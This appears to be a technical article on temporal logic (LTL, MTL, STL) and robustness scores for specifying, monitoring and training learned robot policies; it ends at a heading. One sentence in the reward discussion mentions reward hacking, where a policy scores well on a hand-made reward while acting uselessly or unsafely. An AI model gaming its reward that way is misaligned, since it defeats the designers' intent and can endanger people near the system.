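# Quantitative Temporal Logic for Monitoring and Shaping the Behaviour of Learned Agents

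## Policies, trajectories and temporal logic

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system should behave over time. Its formulas combine logical words such as "and" and "not" with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and each formula is true or false of a whole run of the system. Computer scientists began using it in the late 1970s to reason about programs. Engineers now also apply it to robots and vehicles that learn their behaviour by trial and error. Because nobody has written that behaviour down rule by rule, an exact statement of what the machine should do is useful. Quantitative versions of the logic also give each run a number that measures how strongly it satisfies or violates a formula. The best known is signal temporal logic (STL).

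### A robot, its policy and its runs

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to drive across a room to a charging dock without touching a box on the floor. Its *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here its position, heading and speed. An *action* is something it can do at a given moment, such as turning left or driving forward. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. Running the policy from a starting state produces a sequence of states called a *trajectory*.

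The standard model of this set-up is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a *reward*, a number that the agent receives at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (Curry and Speranzon, 2026) uses close to the smallest useful example, a three-by-three grid with a green goal square and an agent that can face in four directions, which gives 36 states. The agent has four actions (turn left, turn right, go forward, do nothing), so a policy is a table with 36 entries, and there are $4^{36}$ possible tables, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Real robots have continuous states and use a network instead of a table.

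Reinforcement learning searches this space by adjusting the policy to collect more reward. The reward usually depends only on the current state and action, which makes it a *Markovian reward*. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) includes a standard test in which a car must climb out of a valley. The usual reward subtracts a little at every step for the force the car applies and adds 100 when it reaches the top. Under hand-made rewards like this, a policy may score well while doing something useless or unsafe, a failure known as reward hacking.

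Many requirements concern the trajectory rather than any single state in it. A robot standing at its dock is in the same state whether it arrived after eight seconds or eighty, and whether or not it touched the box on the way. "Never touch the box" is the easiest such requirement to handle, since a reward can at least penalize each collision as it happens. Deadlines require a clock, and ordered tasks require a memory of earlier events. In another of Curry and Speranzon's grid worlds, for example, the agent must pick up a key, then open a door, then reach the goal. "Whenever a person comes close, slow down within five seconds" requires a new clock for each approach. A designer can add the missing memory to the state by hand for each task, but temporal logic offers a general language for such rules.

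### Always, eventually, until

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) brought temporal logic into computer science. Earlier work on correctness mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute and halt. An operating system is not supposed to halt, so its correctness depends on what it does while running. Pnueli reduced correctness to invariance, where a property holds throughout a run, and eventuality, where one situation is sure to follow another. The operators $G$ ("always", for "globally") and $F$ ("eventually", for "in the future") express these two notions. Pnueli noted in passing that the framework also covered programs that control robots.

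The logic that grew out of this work is *linear temporal logic* (LTL). Its basic units are atomic propositions, plain statements such as "the robot is at the dock", which are true or false at each step. A trajectory then becomes a sequence $\sigma_0\sigma_1\sigma_2\dots$, where $\sigma_i$ is the set of propositions true at step $i$. Besides "not" and "and", LTL has two basic temporal operators:

- $X\varphi$ ("next") holds at step $i$ if $\varphi$ holds at step $i+1$.
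- $\varphi_1\,U\,\varphi_2$ ("until") holds at step $i$ if $\varphi_2$ holds at some step $j \ge i$, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every step from $i$ up to but not including $j$.

The other two follow from these. $F\varphi$ is short for $\text{true}\;U\,\varphi$, and $G\varphi$ for $\neg F\neg\varphi$: something always holds if its opposite never happens.

Nesting the operators gives patterns that are common in robotics, and *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists several of them. $GF\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ keeps recurring, as in a patrol. $FG\varphi$ means that from some point on $\varphi$ always holds. $G(\varphi_1 \rightarrow F\varphi_2)$ means that every request $\varphi_1$ eventually gets a response $\varphi_2$. The order of the symbols matters and is easy to get wrong. For a robot that should "avoid the epoxy floor",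 the review gives a formula containing $\neg G\,\textit{epoxy}$, which, read strictly, only forbids spending the entire run on the epoxy. The intended rule is $G\neg\textit{epoxy}$.

### Adding the clock

LTL can express the order of events but not how much time passes between them. Pnueli deliberately left aside whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds. That difference is often what matters most for a robot near people, and "eventually" without a deadline is a weak requirement because a response satisfies it however late it comes.

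If time moves in fixed steps, "next" can do some counting. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write "each $p$ is followed by $q$ within two to three steps" as $G(p \rightarrow (XXq \lor XXXq))$. At a hundred steps a second, a five-second window would need five hundred such terms. *Metric temporal logic* (MTL) attaches the time interval to the operator instead. In the notation of Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues (2017), in *Timed Temporal Logics*, the rule that a repair must follow any problem within five minutes becomes

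$$G(\textit{problem} \rightarrow F_{\le 5\,\text{min}}\,\textit{repair}).$$

When a temporal logic uses real time, whether a formula is true can depend on when the system is observed. Bouyer and colleagues give the example of a system that stays in situation $a$ for 3.2 time units and then jumps to $c$. The formula $F_{\le 2}Fc$ says that at some moment within the next two time units, $c$ lies ahead. It is true if the system is observed continuously, because $c$ lies ahead at every moment in that window. If the system is observed only when it jumps, the window contains no observation and the formula is false. Similarly, a robot's trajectory sampled once a second can satisfy "never within half a metre" at every sample even if the robot came closer between samples.

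### Signals and predicates

MTL still starts from propositions that are either true or false, while a robot's sensors measure distances, speeds and angles. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced STL to check the output of simulations. STL works on *signals*, which are real-valued quantities recorded along a trajectory. Its basic unit is the *predicate*, an inequality on signals, such as "the distance to the nearest person is at least 0.5 metres". In standard form, this predicate is $\mu(x) \ge 0$, with $\mu(x) = d_{person} - 0.5$.

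The whole grammar fits on a line:

$$\varphi ::= \top \;\mid\; \mu(x)\ge 0 \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$$

Here $\top$ is the formula that is always true, and $[a,b]$ is a time window counted from the present moment. "Or" and "if … then" come from "not" and "and" in the usual way. The true-or-false meaning at time $t$ is as follows:

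- $\mu(x) \ge 0$ holds if the signal's value at $t$ satisfies the inequality.
- $\neg\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ does not, and $\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2$ holds if both parts do.
- $\varphi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ holds if $\varphi_2$ holds at some time $t'$ between $t+a$ and $t+b$, and $\varphi_1$ holds from $t$ until just before $t'$.
- $F_{[a,b]}\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ holds at some time in the window, and $G_{[a,b]}\varphi$ if it holds at every time in the window. Without a subscript, the window has no end.

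In the "until" clause, $\varphi_1$ has to hold from the current time, not just from the start of the window. Authors differ on whether $\varphi_1$ must still hold when $\varphi_2$ begins, so a formula's meaning can change slightly when it is copied from one tool to another. For computation, one usually replaces continuous time with numbered samples. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a work on translating ordinary language into STL, does this. The clauses stay the same, with sample numbers in place of times.

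Here are four requirements on a delivery robot, with distances in metres, speed $v$ in metres per second and time in seconds.

| In English | In STL |
|---|---|
| Reach the dock within ten seconds. | $F_{[0,10]}\,(d_{dock}\le 0.2)$ |
| Never come within half a metre of a person. | $G\,(d_{person}\ge 0.5)$ |
| Whenever a person is within one metre, slow to 0.3 m/s within five seconds. | $G\,(d_{person}\le 1 \rightarrow F_{[0,5]}\,(v\le 0.3))$ |
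| Collect the parcel within twenty seconds, and do not go to the dock before that. | $(d_{dock}>0.2)\;U_{[0,20]}\;(d_{parcel}\le 0.1)$ |

Each translation involves decisions that the English left open, such as choosing 0.2 metres as the meaning of "reach". The slowing-down rule is looser than it sounds, because the robot may slow to 0.3 m/s for an instant and speed up again with the person still there. If it should stay slow for two seconds, the inner part has to become $F_{[0,5]}G_{[0,2]}(v\le 0.3)$.

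To evaluate a formula on a recorded run, one works from the inside out: first the predicates at every sample, then the operators around them. Suppose the robot produces this run, sampled once a second:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d_{dock}$ | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| $d_{person}$ | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| $v$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

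The dock predicate is true only at second 6, which lies inside the ten-second window, so the deadline formula holds. The person never comes closer than 0.6 metres, so the distance rule also holds, with a margin of 0.1 metres. STL's *robustness* measures this margin. For the slowing-down rule, the person is within a metre at seconds 2, 3 and 4. The speed reaches 0.3 at second 4, which is within five seconds of each, so the rule holds. With a one-second window it would fail, because the person is near at second 2 and the speeds at seconds 2 and 3 are 0.8 and 0.5.

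Suppose the recording had stopped at second 3, when the robot had not yet slowed down but still had until second 7 to do so. Bartocci and colleagues adopt the convention that "eventually" fails if the event has not happened by the end of the recording, while "always" holds if nothing has violated it by then. This gives every finite run a definite verdict, though a rather harsh one in this case. Some runtime monitors return "undecided" instead.

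### Safety and liveness

How much a finite run can settle depends on the kind of requirement. Informally, a *safety* property means that something bad never happens, and a *liveness* property that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both notions exact. A property $P$ is a safety property if every infinite run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can repair the damage:

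$$\sigma\not\models P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall\beta:\ \sigma_{\le i}\,\beta\not\models P,$$

where $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the run up to step $i$ and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning $\alpha$ whatever has some continuation that satisfies it: $\forall\alpha\;\exists\beta:\ \alpha\beta\models P$.

"Never within half a metre of a person" is a safety property, because one close pass violates it permanently. "Eventually reach the dock" is a liveness property, because no finite run can violate it. A robot that has driven in circles for an hour might still get there. The definition of liveness allows any sequence of states as a continuation, including those the robot could not physically produce, so even a robot with a broken axle has not yet violated "eventually reach the dock". Many properties are neither purely safety nor purely liveness.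 "Until" without a time limit combines a safety part ($\varphi_1$ does not fail before $\varphi_2$ holds) with a liveness part ($\varphi_2$ eventually holds), and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Under these definitions, a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. A robot that has not arrived at second eleven has irreparably violated "reach the dock within ten seconds", even though the formula requires something good to happen. This matters for learned policies because running one is often the only practical way to examine it. Finite test runs can never refute an unbounded "eventually" or confirm an unbounded "always". When every operator has a time bound, a run of known length shows whether that run satisfies the formula. For example, if the slowing-down rule applies for the first sixty seconds,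 sixty-five seconds of recording are enough.

### Automata

An agent choosing its next action needs a compact record of how far the run has got, rather than a whole recording to work through. An *automaton* provides this record. It is a machine with a finite number of states that reads the run step by step and moves between its states according to what is true at each step. For $F\,\textit{dock}\wedge G\neg\textit{box}$ ("reach the dock at some point and never touch the box"), three states are enough. The automaton starts in "under way", moves to "arrived" when the robot reaches the dock, and moves from either state to "failed" at the first contact with the box, where it stays. "Arrived" is the accepting state. A *Büchi automaton*, the type that handles infinite runs, accepts a run if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. As Tumova and colleagues explain, an algorithm can translate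 any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, whose size can grow exponentially with the length of the formula but in practice usually stays much smaller. One can then pair the automaton's state with the robot's. In Curry and Speranzon's 36-state grid, with a box added in one of the cells, this gives at most 108 pairs, and each pair contains all the history needed to evaluate the formula. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows how to identify safety and liveness properties from the structure of the automaton. STL fits this scheme less well. Timed automata, which add clocks, can handle time limits, but over continuous signals, proving that a system satisfies an STL formula on every run is in general undecidable. Checking one recorded run is still as easy as in the table above.

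A specification can be used with a learned policy in three ways. The first is to monitor the policy with a program that runs beside it and reports whether the formula holds. *RTAMT* (2025), a software library, generates such monitors from STL formulas. The second is to use the specification as a reward, so that training pushes the policy towards trajectories that satisfy it. Curry and Speranzon did this when they trained an agent on STL robustness. The third is to restrict the policy's actions while it runs, using a shield that removes or replaces any action after which the specification could no longer be satisfied.

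## Robustness as a measure of satisfaction and violation

A true-or-false verdict is the same for a robot that clears a person by one centimetre and a robot that clears the person by two metres. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, illustrate the problem with two signals that both satisfy the rule that whenever the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. A little added noise is enough to make one of them fail. They proposed scoring a signal by its distance from the nearest signal that gets the opposite verdict. Finding that distance directly is rarely practical because it requires the whole set of satisfying signals, so they also gave a recursion that computes a safe estimate from the one signal. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated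 this MTL version for STL, and the STL version is what most authors now mean by robustness.

### The recursion

Write $\rho(\varphi,t)$ for the robustness of formula $\varphi$ at time $t$ on a given trajectory. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(\mu(x)\ge 0,\;t) &= \mu(x_t)\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\;t) &= -\rho(\varphi,t)\\
\rho(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2,\;t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
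\rho(\varphi_1\vee\varphi_2,\;t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t)\big)\\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\;t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\;t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\varphi_1 U_{[a,b]}\varphi_2,\;t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\,\min_{t''\in[t,\,t')}\rho(\varphi_1,t'')\Big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The score of a predicate is its margin, and "not" changes the sign. "And" takes the minimum of its parts' scores because every part must hold, and "always" likewise takes the minimum over time. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one satisfied part or moment is enough. For "until", each time $t'$ in the window has a score, which is the minimum of $\varphi_2$'s score at $t'$ and $\varphi_1$'s scores at every moment before $t'$. The formula's score is the maximum of these values over all $t'$ in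 the window. "If $\varphi_1$ then $\varphi_2$" means "not $\varphi_1$, or $\varphi_2$", so its score is $\max(-\rho(\varphi_1,t),\,\rho(\varphi_2,t))$.

Take a robot that runs for five steps, numbered 0 to 4. Its distance from the nearest obstacle must always exceed 0.5 metres, and its distance from the goal must at some step be below 0.2 metres:

$$\varphi = G_{[0,4]}(d_{obs}>0.5)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,4]}(d_{goal}<0.2).$$

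| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d_{obs}$ | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Margin, $d_{obs}-0.5$ | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $d_{goal}$ | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Margin, $0.2-d_{goal}$ | −2.8 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The "always" part's score is the smallest obstacle margin, 0.3, and the "eventually" part's score is the largest goal margin, 0.1. The whole formula's score is the smaller of the two, 0.1. If the robot had stayed where it was at step 3, the "eventually" part and the whole formula would both score −0.2.

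The same numbers can be used to evaluate "until". Suppose the robot has to stay clear of obstacles only until it reaches the goal, $(d_{obs}>0.5)\,U_{[0,4]}\,(d_{goal}<0.2)$. The five candidate moments for reaching the goal, steps 0 to 4, score −2.8, −1.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0.1. The last score is the minimum of the goal margin at step 4 (0.1) and the obstacle margins at steps 0 to 3 (the smallest is 0.3). The formula's score is the highest of the five, which is again 0.1.

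### What the sign and the size mean

Fainekos and Pappas proved that the score is *sound*, meaning that a trajectory with a positive score satisfies the formula and one with a negative score violates it. Soundness follows from the recursion because a minimum is positive exactly when all its terms are, as "and" requires, and a maximum is positive exactly when at least one term is, as "or" requires. A score of exactly zero does not determine whether the formula is satisfied. At $x=0$, the predicate $x\ge0$ and its negation both score zero, but only the predicate is true. Donzé and Maler count zero as satisfied, which is correct for the predicate but wrong for its negation.

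The size of the score $r$ is a tolerance: the verdict stays the same as long as every predicate value $\mu(x)$ changes by less than $|r|$ at every moment. In the five-step example the predicates are distances, and moving the robot changes its distance from a fixed object by at most the amount it moves. Every recorded position could therefore shift by less than ten centimetres, each in a different direction, and the formula would still hold. A shift of exactly ten centimetres away from the goal at step 4 breaks it.

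The recursion may return less than the true tolerance but never more. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The two ranges together cover −2 to 2, so the signal could move by nearly 2, but the recursion returns 1 because each range scores 1 and it takes the maximum. In an extreme case, the rule "$x\ge0$ or $x\le0$" scores zero at $x=0$ although no signal can violate it. The gap comes from "or", "eventually" and "until". If a formula contains only predicates, "and" and "always", and each predicate scores its exact distance from the boundary, the recursion gives the exact tolerance of any trajectory that satisfies the formula.

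That condition on the predicates matters in practice because STL uses whatever function $\mu$ the designer has written, whereas Fainekos and Pappas score a predicate by how far the state lies from the edge of the region where the predicate is true. Replacing $d_{obs}-0.5\ge0$ by $10\,(d_{obs}-0.5)\ge0$ leaves the rule unchanged and multiplies its score by ten, but the robot is no safer. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) relates the score back to the state. If the predicate functions are Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the state, then robustness is Lipschitz too, because taking minima and maxima does not enlarge differences. With a score of $r$, the rule then still holds under any state disturbance smaller than $r/L$.

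This applies to disturbances to the trajectory, which are different from disturbances to the robot. A five-centimetre push at step 1 may lead a neural-network policy to choose different actions from then on, and the new trajectory may end up metres from the old one. Fainekos and Pappas need a separate guarantee that the system's trajectories stay within some distance $\delta$ of the recorded one. The verdict carries over to all of them only if the robustness exceeds $\delta$. Establishing the distance guarantee is usually the hard part for a learned policy.

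The tolerance can also rule out violations between samples. It does so for the "never too close" rule if the robot cannot get further from its nearest sampled position than the rule's robustness. In the example, the goal distance falls by a metre in one step, so the robot can move at least that far per step and could be half a metre from the nearest sampled position. The obstacle margin of 0.3 is therefore too small to rule out a violation between samples.

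### Margins in time

The recursion measures margins in signal values, so it can fail to capture how close a trajectory came to missing a deadline. Donzé and Maler compare three signals under the rule that $x$ must become positive at some time in a window. One signal is positive for most of the window, another has a brief spike, and the third becomes positive just before the window closes. All three have the same robustness because they reach the same peak, but a slight delay would make the third violate the rule.

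They therefore defined a second measure, *time robustness*, and called the first *space robustness*. Other authors call them temporal and spatial robustness. At each moment, time robustness measures how long each predicate has already kept its current truth value, $\theta^-$, or how long it will continue to keep it, $\theta^+$. These durations are positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false, and the same minima and maxima combine them. If a formula has $\theta^-=s$, delaying the events in the trajectory by less than $|s|$ does not change the verdict. If it has $\theta^+=s$, the verdict also stays the same when the events occur earlier by less than $|s|$.

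In the five-step example, the goal predicate becomes true only at step 4, so $\theta^-$ is zero. The robot satisfies the specification with ten centimetres to spare but no time margin. If it had reached the goal at step 2 and stayed there, it could have arrived two steps later and still satisfied the specification.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two kinds of margin by taking the lowest spatial robustness over all delays up to a chosen limit. In the late version of the example, the robot is still 0.4 metres from the goal at step 4, so a limit of one step gives a combined score of −0.2. Donzé and Maler's combination keeps more detail. For every spatial margin $c$, it requires each predicate to hold with that margin and recomputes the time robustness. The result is a curve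 showing how much delay a trajectory can tolerate at each spatial margin. In the literature, unqualified "robustness" nearly always means the spatial kind.

### Three defects of the minimum

The score in the example depends on only one of the ten distances. If the other nine had all been five metres, the robot would still have scored 0.1. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the *shadowing problem*: improving one part of an "and" does not change the total unless that part was the unique minimum. If several parts tie for the minimum, all of them have to improve before the score rises. Ahmad (2026), in *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, gives the example of two robots that must keep at least a metre from an obstacle. One stays at 1.01 metres throughout and the other stays at five metres except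 for a single moment at 1.01, but both score 0.01.

Letting a single moment determine the robustness value is appropriate for certifying a margin, since one collision makes the run a failure however good the rest of it was. But it discards most of the information in a trajectory, which is a drawback when choosing between trajectories or improving one gradually.

Another difficulty is that the minimum is not smooth. The derivative of $\min(x,y)$ with respect to $x$ jumps from 1 to 0 as $x$ rises past $y$, and methods that improve a trajectory by following derivatives can behave badly at such kinks. Encoding the formula for a mixed-integer solver avoids derivatives, but *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) points out that each "eventually" then needs a binary variable for every time step in its window,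 and the problem soon becomes too large.

The recursion also compares numbers that have different units. For the delivery robot's slowing-down rule, "whenever a person is within one metre, slow to 0.3 m/s within five seconds", it takes the maximum of a distance in metres and a speed in metres per second. At second 1 of the recorded run, the person is 1.4 metres away, which scores 0.4, and the robot later stops, which scores 0.3, so the recursion returns 0.4. Changing the units of one part can also change the score of the whole formula, even when the robot's behaviour is the same. If the goal distance in the five-step example is in centimetres while the obstacle distance remains in metres, the goal part scores 10 instead of 0.1, and the whole formula scores 0.3 instead of 0.1 because the obstacle part now determines the score.

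Differences in scale between signals don't change the sign of the robustness score, so they don't affect monitoring for violations, but they do affect any attempt to maximize the score. Mehdipour and colleagues first rescale every signal to the range from −1 to 1, which makes the numbers comparable. The designer still has to choose the range of each signal, and that choice determines how the score trades off clearance against speed.

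### No "and" can have everything

One might hope to replace the minimum by something better behaved. Varnai and Dimarogonas showed that there is a limit to this. Let $A(x,y)$ be any operator that combines the scores of two parts into a score for "both". Three properties seem reasonable to ask for:

- Soundness: $A$ is positive if both parts are positive, and negative if either is negative.
- Idempotence: $A(x,x)=x$, so repeating a requirement does not change its score.
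- Smoothness: $A$ has continuous derivatives everywhere.

No operator has all three. The proof looks at the point where both parts are exactly zero.

For any fixed $y>0$, soundness makes $A(x,y)$ negative when $x$ is just below zero and positive when $x$ is just above. Since $A$ is continuous, $A(0,y)=0$ for every $y>0$, and so $A(0,0)=0$ too. $A$ therefore stays at zero as $y$ increases from the origin along the line $x=0$, so its derivative with respect to $y$ is zero at the origin. The same argument with $x$ and $y$ exchanged shows that the derivative with respect to $x$ is also zero there.

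If both partial derivatives of a smooth function $A$ were zero at the origin, $A(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ would be negligible compared with $\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$. But idempotence requires $A(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)=\varepsilon$, so the slope along the diagonal would have to be both 0 and 1, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for three or more parts.

Smoothness conflicts with soundness and idempotence at a single point, where every part is on the boundary between satisfied and violated. An operator can be smooth nearly everywhere else and still be sound and idempotent. But training often passes near this point, because a policy that has failed all its requirements reaches it when it starts to meet them together.

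### What the alternatives give up

The most common replacement is the *log-sum-exp* approximation, which depends on a sharpness parameter $k>0$:

$$\widetilde{\min}(a_1,\dots,a_m)=-\frac1k\ln\sum_i e^{-ka_i},\qquad \widetilde{\max}(a_1,\dots,a_m)=\frac1k\ln\sum_i e^{ka_i}.$$

Both approximations are smooth. The first lies below the true minimum and the second above the true maximum, in each case by at most $\ln(m)/k$. They are not idempotent, since two equal inputs $a$ give $a-\ln(2)/k$ for the minimum. Overestimating the maximum is the more serious problem because it can give a violation a positive score. Suppose the robot stands 0.25 metres from the goal at all five steps. Every goal margin is −0.05, so the robot never reaches the goal, but with $k=10$ the smoothed "eventually" scores $-0.05+\ln(5)/10\approx0.11$. The error bound also grows with the number of samples. For a window of 500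 samples and $k=10$, it is 0.62 metres, more than the half metre that the robot has to keep from obstacles.

Two methods restore the guarantee that a positive score means satisfaction. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) replaces the maximum with a weighted average, $\sum_i a_ie^{ka_i}/\sum_i e^{ka_i}$, which never exceeds the largest input. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) keeps log-sum-exp for "or" and subtracts the largest possible error. With either method, the designer should first rewrite the formula so that "not" applies only to predicates, because changing the sign of an underestimate makes it an overestimate. Fainekos and Pappas showed that this rewriting does not change robustness.

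The drawback is that some satisfying trajectories now get negative scores. With the weighted average for maxima and log-sum-exp for minima, the five-step example scores about 0.07 at $k=10$, close to the exact value of 0.1. At $k=2$ it scores −0.48, even though the trajectory satisfies the specification.

Raising $k$ reduces the error but brings shadowing back, because almost all of the derivative again falls on one term. Uzun, Elango and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures*, show how this can trap an optimizer. A vehicle must travel from $(0,0)$ to $(8,0)$ through nine points, moving at most 1.5 units between consecutive points, and at least one point must lie inside a given circle. In the initial plan, the second point is nearest the circle. With $k=25$, the optimizer moves almost only that point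 toward the circle, but the point can't reach it while staying within 1.5 units of the start. Some later points could reach the circle, but they hardly move, so the plan fails.

A common compromise is to start with a low $k$ and raise it during optimization. *STLCG++* (2025), a method for computing derivatives of STL robustness, describes this as usual practice in deep learning. Uzun and colleagues object that it complicates the optimization and may undermine convergence guarantees.

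Mehdipour and colleagues replaced minima and maxima by averages. In their *arithmetic-geometric mean* (AGM) robustness, with all scores scaled to lie between −1 and 1, an "and" of $m$ parts scores

$$\Big(\prod_i(1+a_i)\Big)^{1/m}-1\ \text{ if every } a_i>0,\qquad \frac1m\sum_i\min(a_i,0)\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is sound and idempotent, and when all the parts are positive, improving any of them raises the score. But it is discontinuous. If one part scores 0.3 and the other rises through zero, the total jumps from 0 to 0.14. "Eventually" averages the positive scores over the whole window, so a robot that reaches the goal for one step out of five gets a fifth of the score of one that is equally close to it at all five. The score therefore rewards staying at the goal. A designer may well want this, but the specification requires only one visit.

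Varnai and Dimarogonas designed an operator that keeps soundness and idempotence and avoids the jump. Let $m$ be the smallest score and $r_i=(a_i-m)/m$ the relative gap between part $i$ and the smallest. Then

$$A=\frac{\sum_i a_i\,e^{-\nu r_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\nu r_i}}\ \text{ if } m>0,\qquad A=\frac{\sum_i m\,e^{r_i}e^{\nu r_i}}{\sum_i e^{\nu r_i}}\ \text{ if } m<0,$$

and $A=0$ if $m=0$. A larger $\nu$ brings it closer to the plain minimum. Its derivatives are continuous wherever a single part is the smallest, and when all the parts are equal and nonzero, improving any one of them raises the total. It is not *monotone*, however: improving a part can lower the score. With $\nu=3$ and one part fixed at −1, raising the other from −1 to −0.6 lifts the total from −1 to about −0.92. Raising it further, to 1, lowers the total to almost −1 again. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that this is unavoidable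 for any operator with their full list of properties, which also includes giving proportionally larger totals when all the inputs grow by the same factor.

Uzun and colleagues went the other way and gave up idempotence. For two positive scores with equal weights their *generalized-mean* operator is

$$(\varepsilon^2+x^2y^2)^{1/4}-\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

which is close to the geometric mean $\sqrt{xy}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. A similar formula based on squares covers the case where a part is negative. The operator has continuous derivatives everywhere and always has the correct sign. With $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, two scores of 0.1 combine to 0.0999, so the loss of idempotence looks trivial. Close to zero it is larger: two scores of 0.0001 combine to about 0.00002. The kink has become a very tight bend, and an optimizer taking ordinary steps may not notice the difference. The practical gain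 probably comes more from the averaging. In the vehicle problem, all nine points feel some pull towards the circle, and the optimizer finds a plan that enters it.

The table shows each operator's result for the two parts of the five-step example, with 0.3 and 0.1 treated as already scaled, and for the same pair when the goal part is violated by 0.1.

| "And" operator | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.3 and −0.1 | What it lacks |
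|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.100 | −0.100 | Smoothness |
| Log-sum-exp, $k=10$ | 0.087 | −0.102 | Idempotence; some satisfying runs score below zero |
| AGM | 0.196 | −0.050 | Continuity |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas, $\nu=3$ | 0.100 | −0.100 | Full smoothness; monotonicity |
| Generalized mean, $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ | 0.173 | −0.071 | Idempotence |

Most of these scores no longer tell us how large a disturbance the trajectory can tolerate. AGM gives 0.196 to a trajectory that a disturbance of 0.1 can push into violation, and the generalized mean gives it 0.173. If an approximation never exceeds true robustness, a positive score is still a valid, if pessimistic, tolerance. For the other operators, one should compute the ordinary robustness of the finished trajectory before making any claim about its margin.

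It is unclear whether better-behaved operators help a learner, although their properties suggest they should. Varnai and Dimarogonas compared three of them on a small task in which a simulated robot had to visit each of two nearby regions at least once every four seconds. They ran a policy-search algorithm 25 times in each condition, with no, weak or strong guidance from a controller that steered exploration towards the regions.

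| Runs that found a feasible solution | No guidance | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

When their operator succeeded, it satisfied the task 20 to 25% sooner than the minimum did. But without guidance, the plain minimum succeeded in 21 of the 25 runs and their operator in only 15. They suspect that AGM did poorly because its score jumps and because it gives large rewards for improving parts that are already doing well. These results cover one task and one algorithm, so they don't rank the operators in general, but they suggest that removing shadowing can make it easier for learning to move toward the wrong solution.

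Robustness also usually has many local maxima, which smoothing does not address. A robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and if its trajectory has settled on the wrong side, robustness may have to fall before it can rise. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *STL-SVPIO*, identify this as the main weakness of gradient methods for STL. Their method optimizes a population of candidate action sequences at once and adds a force that pushes similar candidates apart, so that some are likely to end up on the correct side.

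## Runtime monitors and their verdicts on unfinished runs

A monitor can work offline, on the recording of a finished run, or online, during the run. Offline monitoring applies the robustness recursion once, which is often sufficient for testing. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) describes two exceptions. A robot's onboard computer may lack the memory to store the whole run, and a simulation that takes hours wastes most of that time if it breaks the rule in the first minute. An online monitor has to get a useful result from part of a trajectory, store little and keep pace with the sensors.

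### The robustness interval

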